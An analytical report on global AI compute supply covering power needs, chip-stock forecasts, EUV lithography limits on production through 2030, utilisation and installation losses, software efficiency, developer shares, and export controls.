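Epoch AI breaks the overhead into three parts, using specifications for Nvidia's GB200 systems and industry figures for cooling. For a chip rated at 1,000 watts, processors and other parts in the server raise the total to 1,530 watts. Switches and other equipment outside the servers bring it to about 1,740 watts. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 40% at peak, so the facility draws about 2,440 watts per chip, of which the chip uses 41%.

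Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would require about 30 GW of facility power, roughly the peak demand of New York State. This estimate multiplies the power used by the chips by an overhead factor rounded to 2.5, so the chips alone would use about 12 GW. That is consistent with the "over 10 gigawatts" that The Decoder reported for the hardware in January 2026.

Epoch AI's cost model uses 14% for cooling and other overheads because it describes an average over the year, which would reduce the 30 GW to 24 GW. At the model's 71% average use, the chips would draw about 17 GW. Any of these three figures could be reported as the power needed for AI.

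Older forecasts also base power demand on chip supply. RAND, a US research organisation, estimated that AI data centres would need about 21 GW in 2025, 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). For the later figures, it assumed that chip supply would keep growing exponentially. ITPro's *Data center power demand to triple in US off AI boom* describes a report that gives a wide range for US data centres' power demand, partly because its scenarios assume different numbers of GPU shipments.

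Utilities can use such estimates to plan for demand, but not to judge whether power is short. Epoch AI reached its figure of 30 GW by assuming that every chip ever sold is running at full power, so the figure would have been the same if a million of them had been in a warehouse.

Figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) provide a partial check on whether all the chips were running. They imply that AI-focused data centres used an average of about 18 GW in 2025, based on a third of 485 terawatt-hours. If the capacity implied by Epoch AI's count doubled during the year to reach 30 GW, it averaged about 22 GW. Data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity, which would be about 13–18 GW if all the chips were running. The IEA's figure is, if anything, a little high for that.

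The growth rates, however, suggest that some chips may have been idle. According to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, but the chip count implies that it should have roughly doubled. A different definition of an AI data centre could also explain the shortfall, especially one that includes a lot of older equipment. The IEA's figures aren't precise enough to show which explanation is right, and the agency itself asks technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically.

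Observations of individual sites are more promising because they aren't derived from chip sales. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks through satellite images and permits have about 20 GW of facility power. That is two thirds of the 30 GW needed for chips sold by the end of 2025, and a smaller share of what chips need now. The remaining chips could be in buildings outside the survey or in storage, and an incomplete list of sites can't show which.

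Utilities and data-centre owners have the missing information. Utilities know when they connected each large site and how much power it has drawn every month since, and owners know when the chips arrived and first ran a customer's work. If the owners of even a few dozen large sites published both sets of dates, researchers could measure how long chips sit unused for lack of power and whether that delay is growing.

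## How much AI computing could chip factories supply by 2030?

Some forecasters start from recent chip production and assume a growth rate. Others count the machines that print the most advanced chips and calculate the most those machines could make. Actual output has so far been close to the growth forecasts or somewhat above them. The best-known estimate of the physical limit is about 200 GW of new AI chips a year by 2030, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

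### Forecasts from growth rates

Epoch AI estimated in its 2024 study of AI scaling that 100 million H100e (range 20 to 400 million) could be available for a single training run in 2030, based on chip output growing 30–100% a year.

Most of that range comes from compounding. Suppose chipmakers produced 2 million H100s in 2024 and each year's chips were 40% faster than the previous year's. If output grew 30% a year, all the chips made by the end of 2030 would add up to about 160 million H100e. At 100% a year, the total would be 1.5 billion. A developer with 26% of the total would have about 40 million H100e in the first case and 390 million in the second.

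In April 2025, Dean made a forecast for a shorter period. He expected the world's stock to grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He got this rate by multiplying his 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency by 1.65-fold growth in production. For production, he assumed that packaging and HBM capacity would double each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Memory makers, for example, were moving from stacks of 8 dies to stacks of 12 and 16. He gave no range for the result.

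Europe 2031 forecasts furthest ahead, with AI data centres growing from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, had earlier projected 435 GW by 2030. Europe 2031 forecasts slower growth, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. In its forecast, capacity grows about 2.2-fold a year at first but only 1.25-fold in the final year, which adds about 75 GW. If performance per watt kept improving 1.34-fold a year, 370 GW would provide roughly a billion H100e.

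### The record so far

Only Dean made a forecast for a date that has passed. He expected a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's sales data put the total at about 20 million. But the two totals cover different chips. Dean's includes about 2 million H100e from before 2023, and it is smaller than the sum of his yearly production figures, presumably because he deducted some retired chips. Epoch AI's total doesn't deduct retired chips, leaves out the smaller chip designers and includes chips not yet installed.

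Comparing production since the start of 2023 avoids most of these problems:

| H100e produced | Dean's figures (April 2025) | Estimate from sales data |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| 2024 | 5 million | 5 million |
| 2025 | 11 million | 13 million |
| Total | 18 million | 19–20 million |

(The sales estimates for 2024 and 2025 follow from the 20 million total and Epoch AI's finding that the stock tripled in 2025.)

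Dean's total of 18 million H100e was about 9% too low, or as much as 18% too low if the designers missing from the data supplied a tenth of the world's compute. But if every chip took three months to install, only about 15.5 million H100e would have been running at the end of 2025, and his total would have been too high as an estimate of chips in use.

The close match is also partly luck. By April 2025, the rows for 2023 and 2024 were estimates of the past, not forecasts, and Dean's figure for 2023 was too high. He forecast that production would grow 2.2-fold in 2025, but newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold.

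That error came from factory output. The area of silicon in AI chips grew much more than he projected, while performance per unit of area grew a little less. He correctly assumed that TSMC's CoWoS capacity and the world's HBM supply would both roughly double in 2025, but he probably deducted too much for manufacturing difficulty, since packaging yields improved during the year. AI chips also took a larger share of the HBM.

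Dean's 2023 figure exceeded Epoch AI's mostly because of chips from companies other than Nvidia. He attributed 1.2 million H100e to Nvidia that year, close to Epoch AI's 1.1 million, but added 0.8 million for Google and everyone else, where Epoch AI has only 0.2 million. Some of that difference arises because Epoch AI's series for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start in 2024.

Dean's forecast of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 now looks more likely to be too low than too high. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will reach about 135 million by then. It would be 100 million if sales grew only 1.4-fold in 2027, but the forecasts of packaging capacity imply growth of 1.5-fold to 2.1-fold even if the chips don't improve.

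The 2024 forecast is harder to judge because its target date is four years away. If chip output grows 30–100% a year and chips get 40% faster each year, compute sold should grow 1.8-fold to 2.8-fold a year. The trend since 2024, 2.5-fold a year, is near the top of that range. Epoch AI's central estimate implied about 380 million H100e worldwide in 2030. To reach that from 20 million, the stock would have to grow only 1.8-fold a year.

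### The lithography ceiling

None of these growth rates can continue indefinitely. Patel expects the production of EUV tools to become the binding constraint by 2028 or 2029, and he has tried to calculate how much AI hardware those tools could support. In each pass, an EUV tool prints one layer on a whole wafer. A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, and about 20 of them need EUV. His calculation runs as follows:

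| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EUV passes for a gigawatt's 3 nm wafers | 55,000 × 20 | 1.1 million |
| Passes with 5 nm and memory wafers added | Patel's estimate | about 2 million |
| Passes per tool per year | 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime | 591,000 |
| Tools per gigawatt | 2 million ÷ 591,000 | 3.4, rounded up to 3.5 |
| Tools in 2030 | 250–300 today, plus 70 to 100 more each year | about 700 |
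| New AI chips per year | 700 ÷ 3.5 | 200 GW |

Patel doesn't explain how he gets from 1.1 million passes to 2 million. If a 5 nm wafer needs about 14 passes, as figures on the website Live in the Future imply, each memory wafer must need about five.

The 200 GW is the amount that could be added each year if every EUV tool in the world were used to make AI chips. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030. That would take about a quarter of the tools, which Patel considers reasonable.

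The factories to hold all these tools don't exist yet. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 200 GW would take about 920,000 3 nm wafers a month, five times what TSMC was making in June 2026. A shortage of clean rooms or other equipment could therefore stop growth before a shortage of lithography tools does.

A ceiling in gigawatts also depends on how much power the chips from each wafer draw. If new chips used 50% more power per square millimetre, the same number of wafers would fill 300 GW of data centres instead of 200 GW, but might not do 50% more computation. And if Patel was counting only the chips' own power, data centres housing 200 GW of chips would need roughly 400 GW.

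Europe 2031 uses Patel's numbers to check its forecast. It calculates that the growing fleet of EUV tools could in theory produce 780–870 GW from 2026 onwards, or 390–430 GW if AI got half. It calls this a conservative upper bound, but its forecast would use nearly all of it. Adding up Patel's tools year by year gives about 680 GW by the end of 2030 and 890 GW by the end of 2031. AI would need about 40–50% of all EUV capacity over the whole period to add 340 GW. The 20 GW that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026 would occupy about 70 tools, less than a quarter of the fleet, so AI's share would have to rise quickly.

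### Why ASML can't simply build more

An EUV tool is possibly the most complicated machine made in volume. Its light source drops beads of molten tin and hits each one three times with a laser to produce extreme-ultraviolet light. About 18 mirrors, each coated with many near-perfect layers, guide the light. The wafer and the mask accelerate in opposite directions at around nine times the force of gravity while staying aligned to within a few nanometres. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make the optics. ASML assembles each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

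Patel concluded in March 2026 that ASML could make only slightly more than 100 tools a year by 2030, even if it expanded very aggressively. The company's plans have already overtaken that estimate:

| Year | Patel's assumption, March 2026 | ASML's plans, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | about 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | not given | about 110, if it goes ahead |
| 2030 | a little over 100 | no target yet |

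ASML shipped 44 of these tools in 2025. In July, ASML (2026) announced that it would increase its capacity by 30% in 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. It can do both in its existing buildings, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the July earnings call. In *ASML Earnings*, Morningstar considers the 2028 increase very likely because customers have started making down payments.

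By October ASML was saying even this wouldn't be enough. It is looking for ways to raise 2028 capacity further but has set no new target, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It has also started building a large extension in Eindhoven, but CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that the first phase won't be finished until 2029.

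These plans raise the ceiling only modestly, because tools that already exist or were already planned make up most of the 2030 fleet. If ASML made 110 tools a year from 2028 to 2030, the world would have about 755 at the end of 2030 instead of 700, and the ceiling would rise from 200 GW to 216 GW. Even if production kept growing 30% a year until 2030, the fleet would reach only about 865 tools, enough for 247 GW. ASML's plans would also deliver tools earlier, providing an average of about 700 throughout 2030, whereas Patel's fleet reaches 700 only at the end of that year, when the last tools have hardly printed anything.

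ASML's customers could easily afford a faster expansion. In the third quarter of 2026, 17 EUV tools brought in $4.6 billion, or about $270 million each. At that price, the 3.5 tools needed for a gigawatt of computing cost a little under $1 billion and last for years, while the gigawatt costs about $50 billion. ASML and its main customers have also agreed on higher prices, which Tom's Hardware says will take full effect from 2028. This gives ASML more reason to expand than it had when it kept its prices down. The obstacle is the time it takes to train specialists and expand a supply chain of thousands of companies.

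### How fast a tool really works

The most questionable number in Patel's calculation is 75 wafers an hour. ASML's current model is rated at 230 an hour. Live in the Future assumes an average of about 200 an hour for roughly 7,000 productive hours a year, or 1.4 million passes per tool. If that were right, 700 tools could support 490 GW a year.

But the rated speed applies to a fairly low dose of light. The dose affects how many wafers a tool can expose in an hour, according to an article on ASML's newer machines by SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm. A chipmaker that needs a stronger dose for a clean pattern has to run the tool more slowly. Tools in a working factory also spend time waiting for wafers and checks.

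Other evidence is much closer to Patel's figure. Another article on Live in the Future cites a 2018 ASML rule that one tool could print a single layer on 45,000 wafers a month, or about 68 an hour at 90% uptime. SemiAnalysis had earlier estimated that ten tools could make only about 15,000 3 nm wafers a month, or 46 passes an hour per tool.

The chip industry's output also supports the lower speed. At the end of 2025, factories were making about 360,000 wafers a month at 5 nm and 3 nm, which would have taken around 6 million EUV passes. At Patel's speed, 275 tools could do nearly 14 million passes a month, leaving about 8 million for memory and other chips. At 1.4 million passes a year each, the same tools could do 32 million a month. In that case, either memory and other chips were using over four times as much EUV as all 5 nm and 3 nm wafers, or much of the fleet was idle. Neither is likely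 when customers are trying to order tools for 2030.

Patel deliberately ignores future gains in tool speed. ASML plans to introduce a model in early 2027 that processes 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one, and it sells upgrades for older tools. RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026) quotes ASML's chief executive as saying these upgrades already give customers significant capacity. But memory makers are replacing several exposures on older machines with a single EUV pass, so each memory wafer will need more EUV.

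Changing the inputs gives the following ceilings:

| Change | New AI chips per year |
|---|---|
| None | 200 GW |
| AI gets half of all EUV capacity | 100 GW |
| 755 tools | 216 GW |
| Tools work 30% faster | 260 GW |
| Each tool makes 1.4 million passes a year | 490 GW |
| Memory wafers need two more EUV passes | 170 GW |
| 755 tools, 30% faster, half for AI | 140 GW |

AI's share matters most among the plausible changes, and it depends on what the makers of phones, PCs and ordinary processors will pay.

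### When the ceiling would bind

The table below converts the ceiling into H100e so that it can be compared with the sales trend. It assumes that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips contains 360,000 to 710,000 chips, depending on what Patel meant by a gigawatt, and that each chip counts as 5 H100e. It also assumes that performance per watt improves 1.34-fold a year after 2027, that AI gets half of all EUV capacity, and that ASML's deliveries follow its plans, with 110 tools a year from 2028.

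| Year | EUV tools (average) | Most H100e the tools could support | H100e sold if 2.5-fold growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 380 | 100–195 million | 80 million |
| 2028 | 480 | 165–325 million | 205 million |
| 2029 | 590 | 270–540 million | 515 million |
| 2030 | 700 | 430–855 million | 1,290 million |

On these assumptions, the current trend would reach the ceiling between 2028 and 2030, which fits Patel's prediction. This date is less sensitive to the inputs than the 200 GW figure. Near the end of the decade, the ceiling rises only about 1.6-fold a year (1.2-fold from the number of tools and 1.34-fold from performance per watt), while sales on the current trend rise 2.5-fold. If tools were twice as fast, or if AI got all of them instead of half, the trend could continue for only about another year and a half.

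A forecaster who extends 2.5-fold growth to 2030 is therefore assuming a large change in how factories make chips. Once the ceiling limits growth, about 1.6-fold a year would be a better assumption. Dean used a different method and got a similar rate of 1.7-fold a year after 2027. He expected the area of chips produced to grow only 1.25-fold a year, and combined this with his efficiency gain.

### New factories and ways around the limit

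New chip factories can relieve a shortage of clean rooms, but they don't raise the limit set by the supply of EUV tools, because they compete for the same tools. This is a particular problem for Elon Musk, whose planned Terafab is now among ASML's customers. Patel says that Musk wants to make a million wafers a month, which no company has done with a single process. If each were a 3 nm wafer needing 20 EUV passes, he would need about 400 tools, more than the world will have at the end of 2026.

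Memory makers are also competing for the tools. They plan to open several very large factories in phases over the coming years. Memory accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, close to its share of EUV passes in Patel's calculation.

ASML's new High-NA tools print finer patterns and can print in one pass what older tools need several for. Intel and Samsung plan to use them in volume production from 2028, but TSMC doesn't plan to until 2030 or 2031.

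Patel's interviewer was sceptical of the ceiling because companies had found ways around the hard limits people once predicted for data centres. He suggested making AI chips on 7 nm lines, which can print their patterns with repeated exposures on older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and hoped this might add 50 or 100 GW. But he assumed about 150,000 wafers a month, which would support only 33 GW a year at 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, even if a 7 nm wafer were as useful as a 3 nm one. The memory would still need EUV. Patel thinks companies might make AI chips this way if compute became valuable enough, but considers it unlikely because weaker chips have to split each job into more pieces and lose time passing data between them.

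Designers could also save EUV capacity by using ordinary memory, which needs much less wafer area than HBM. If this cut the memory wafers for a gigawatt from 170,000 to 50,000, the ceiling would rise to nearly 290 GW. But the chips would be much slower, because along the same length of a chip's edge, a stack of the newest HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second and ordinary memory at most 0.13. The interviewer suggested that AI agents working unattended might not need the speed. Patel replied that Anthropic could already offer a mode at half the speed for perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the price, but doesn't, because nobody wants a slow model.

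China could eventually make chipmaking tools that ASML's total doesn't include. Its 7 nm factories still depend on ASML's DUV tools, but Patel expects China to make its own DUV tools by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls this number a shot in the dark. He also expects China to have working EUV tools by then, but not to make many of them. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working EUV tool to mass production, so Chinese tools are much more likely to matter in a forecast for 2035 than for 2030.

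## What does a count of chips leave out?

A chip count leaves out whether the chips have been bought, installed and put to work. It also leaves out how much each working chip contributes to AI, which depends on its memory, its connections to other chips and the software it runs. Some of these omissions change a total by a few percent and others by a factor of several. Only some disappear when a forecaster looks at growth rates instead of totals.

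### From sale to operation

Epoch AI's sales count includes chips that have arrived but are not yet running. Some enter the count even earlier, because Nvidia can record a sale when a server maker receives the chips, before a cloud company receives the finished server.

Installation times vary. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it was giving the time in weeks.

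If chips start running one quarter after their sale, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). With a delay of two quarters, only 12 million were. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of about one. A delay of half a quarter would put about 18 million H100e in operation. The delay, including any time chips spent waiting for power, therefore kept between 10% and 40% of the stock out of operation, most likely about 20%.

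### Finished chips in storage

Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, Reuters reported. They were undelivered because governments had not yet decided whether Nvidia could deliver them, not because demand was weak. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at roughly $27,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware.

The stock was equal to about 5% of the computing power sold in 2025. A count of sales leaves it out, but a forecaster who started from wafers or packaging would have included it and overestimated the supply. The H20s that Nvidia wrote off earlier that year matter much less, because they total only about 100,000 H100e.

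A count of chips includes chips that are not in use. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If they rented for $2.74 an hour, the price of an H100 in October, they would bring in about $39 million a day.

It is unclear whether sales data include the Hong Kong chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At $27,000 each, that would be fewer than 90,000 chips. The rest of the Hong Kong chips must have been sold earlier or still be unsold, and a count of sales would leave out any unsold chips.

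### Busy chips run far below their peak

Meta achieved 40% utilisation in training Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is fairly reliable, but it is a share of the H100's peak 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's chip counts use peak 8-bit speed, which is twice as high, so the same run reached 20% of that peak.

The evidence on serving is weaker. Dean assumes an average utilisation of 10%, because a company often can't group its users' requests into large batches. He tested this on OpenAI in 2024. If the company used 75,000 H100s for serving at 10% utilisation, it would process about 2 trillion tokens a day, counting both users' input and the models' output.

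In February of that year, Sam Altman said OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day. Dean estimated 2 trillion tokens from this figure by guessing how quickly use grew during the year and assuming that the models read as many tokens as they wrote. The two numbers agree, but with so many guesses involved, 5% or 20% would probably have looked acceptable too.

Hardware failures also reduce output, especially in training. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so one broken GPU or cable can halt thousands of others until the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the model. If each chip, with its share of cables and other parts, failed once every five years on average, a run on 16,000 chips would stop about every three hours. If each stop set the run back 15 minutes, the developer would lose about 9% of the chips' time.

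At the same failure rate, a run on 16 million chips would have a failure every ten seconds. The developer couldn't restart the whole run each time, so it would need a way to carry on without the broken parts. If the length of Meta's run includes its stoppages, the 40% already allows for them, and a forecaster who deducted failures again would be counting them twice.

### Equal peak speeds, unequal output

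The H100 and H200 have the same peak speed but different memory. Dean gives the H100 90 GB of memory and 3.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the H200 141 GB and 4.8 terabytes per second. His bandwidth figure for the H100 is halfway between those of two versions of the chip.

Suppose a company serves a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, and the record of each user's conversation takes up another 1 GB. The model occupies 70 GB, and conversations fill the rest of the memory. For every new token, the chip has to read everything in its memory once:

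| | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory left for conversations | 20 GB | 71 GB |
| Users served at once | 20 | 71 |
| Passes through memory per second | 40 | 34 |
| Tokens per second, all users | 800 | 2,400 |
| Share of peak arithmetic used | 6% | 17% |

The H200 produces three times as many tokens as the H100, although it has only a third more bandwidth and 57% more memory. Most of its advantage comes from the fact that the model nearly fills the H100's memory, leaving little for serving users. With a very small model, the H200's advantage would shrink to the difference in bandwidth. Both chips use only a small part of their arithmetic capacity, so Dean's 10% seems plausible for this kind of work.

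Good connections between chips can make up for much of the missing memory. If the company links eight H100s and splits one copy of the model between them, the model takes up 70 GB of their combined 720 GB. The chips can then serve 650 users at once and produce 26,000 tokens per second, about four times as many as eight separate H100s. Eight linked H200s would be only about 1.4 times as fast as the linked H100s. A chip count would be eight H100e in every case. These speeds assume that the links add no delay, and in practice slow links could remove much of the gain.

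Counting bandwidth instead of arithmetic would create different errors. The start-up Cerebras makes the WSE-3, a single processor the size of a wafer. In Dean's table, it has as much memory bandwidth as 5,800 H100s but can store only 44 GB, about half as much as one H100. The company in the example would need two WSE-3s just to hold its model.

A chip's speed also depends on the number format. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed because it understands that major developers now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and inference. For chips that don't support those formats, it uses the 16-bit speed (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). A developer whose training method still needs 16-bit numbers gets only half the computing power counted for its H100s.

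### Better software

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. One method, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a large one. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean expects distillation and other advances to shrink the leading company's best model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, even as it becomes more capable. That would cut the arithmetic for each token by 80%.

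Estimates of the actual rate of progress differ widely, and most measure something else, such as prices or energy use. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that AI prices were falling 13-fold a year. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which leaves a factor of about ten for everything else. Lovins estimates that the energy needed for a given task may fall by 75% a year, which would be a fourfold gain. More efficient chips account for a factor of about 1.34 of that, which leaves a factor of about three.

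Neither number measures progress in algorithms alone. Prices also fall when competition cuts profit margins or when companies serve more users per chip, and Lovins was describing energy, not cost. But the gap between the two numbers gives some idea of how uncertain software progress is. Over three years, a threefold gain each year would multiply what a chip can do by 27, and a tenfold gain each year would multiply it by 1,000. That difference is much larger than any plausible error in the number of chips.

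A count of chips leaves out improvements in software. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, the supply of useful AI work triples even if the number of chips and the FLOP they perform stay the same. Forecasters sometimes account for this by multiplying FLOP by the efficiency gain, and call the result *effective compute*.

A forecaster can include gains from better algorithms in supply, as more effective compute, or in demand, as fewer FLOP per task, but including them in both would count them twice. The gains also vary by task, and they are little help in estimating the compute needed for work that no earlier model could do.

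Software progress also depends partly on the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A shortage of chips would therefore probably slow the search for better algorithms.

### Who can use the chips

A world total doesn't show how much compute any one developer has. Epoch AI estimates that the five US developers with the most compute were using about 6 million H100e between them at the end of 2025:

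| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

If 16 million H100e were running, these developers had 38% of the total. The rest went to other AI companies and to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements. Ownership is more concentrated than use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, but they rent much of it out. Google, for example, owns about a quarter of the total, and roughly half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

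Dean expected use to become more concentrated. He put OpenAI's share at about 5% at the end of 2024 and projected that the leading company would have 20% by the end of 2027, with the largest two or three each having 15–20%. The leader's compute would grow 40-fold in three years, because the world's stock would grow tenfold and the leader's share would grow fourfold. His forecast for late 2025 was 9%. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had 9% of the compute sold by then, or 11% of the compute in operation, so his forecast has been close so far.

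Export controls determine much of the distribution of chips between countries. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2026 it started to consider licences for the H200 case by case, with conditions including that shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to US customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Beijing then limited imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China.

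Prices show how scarce the chips are in mainland China. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) there, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. The eight chips would cost about $216,000 at the official price, though the server price also includes other parts.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Dean estimated that China used about 14% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, partly because he assumed that it used about half of the chips outside the US and China, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore.

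A US rule released on 16 November 2026 targets remote access to chips. Exporters will need a licence for chips going to any data centre that they know provides more than 12 million TPP to a company with its headquarters or parent in China or certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is only about 760 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such a company, so a government can change who has compute even when no chips are made or moved.

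### From a million chips to a year's computation

Suppose a million H100s leave the factory on 1 January. At peak 8-bit speed, each could do 6.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Suppose also that 5% stay in storage, like the H200s in 2025, and that the rest start running after three months. Of the chips in service, suppose 5% are under repair or held as spares, though this figure is a guess.

For utilisation, the example follows OpenAI's split in 2025, when research and development took about half of its compute and inference the other half. With 40% utilisation in the first half and 10% in the second, the average is 25%:

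| Step | Multiply by | FLOP in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed all year | – | 6.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Chips in storage | 0.95 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Three months before operation | 0.75 | 4.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Repairs and spares | 0.95 | 4.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Utilisation | 0.25 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |

The chips deliver about 17% of their theoretical maximum. The half used for research performs 8.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for about 17 training runs the size of Grok 4's. The half used for inference performs 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for about 10 quadrillion tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters.

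The total depends most on utilisation. At 15%, it would fall to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and at 40% it would rise to 1.7 × 10²⁸. If the research half used 16-bit arithmetic, the total would fall by 40%. If the million chips left the factory evenly through the year, most could run for only a few months before December, and the total would fall to about 4 × 10²⁷.

If any of these fractions stays the same from year to year, it cancels out of the growth rate. For example, a constant installation delay or a constant share of chips in storage would cancel out. If the delay changes, it affects growth only until it settles at its new length.

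Utilisation probably doesn't cancel out of the growth rate, because the mix of work is changing. OpenAI used a larger share of its compute for research and development in 2024 than in 2025. If that share fell from 50% to 30% in a year, average utilisation in the example would fall from 25% to 19%, and 2.5-fold growth in chips would produce only 1.9-fold growth in computation. Memory and connections don't cancel out either as long as they improve at a different rate from arithmetic, as they have recently. Software progress also compounds every year. With 2.5-fold growth in chips, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year if software improved threefold, and 25-fold if it improved tenfold.

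A count of the world's chips doesn't show changes in each developer's share of them, and a developer whose share rises can grow its compute faster than the total. OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers with a combined 20% of the world's compute kept growing at about those rates, they would have roughly 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's.
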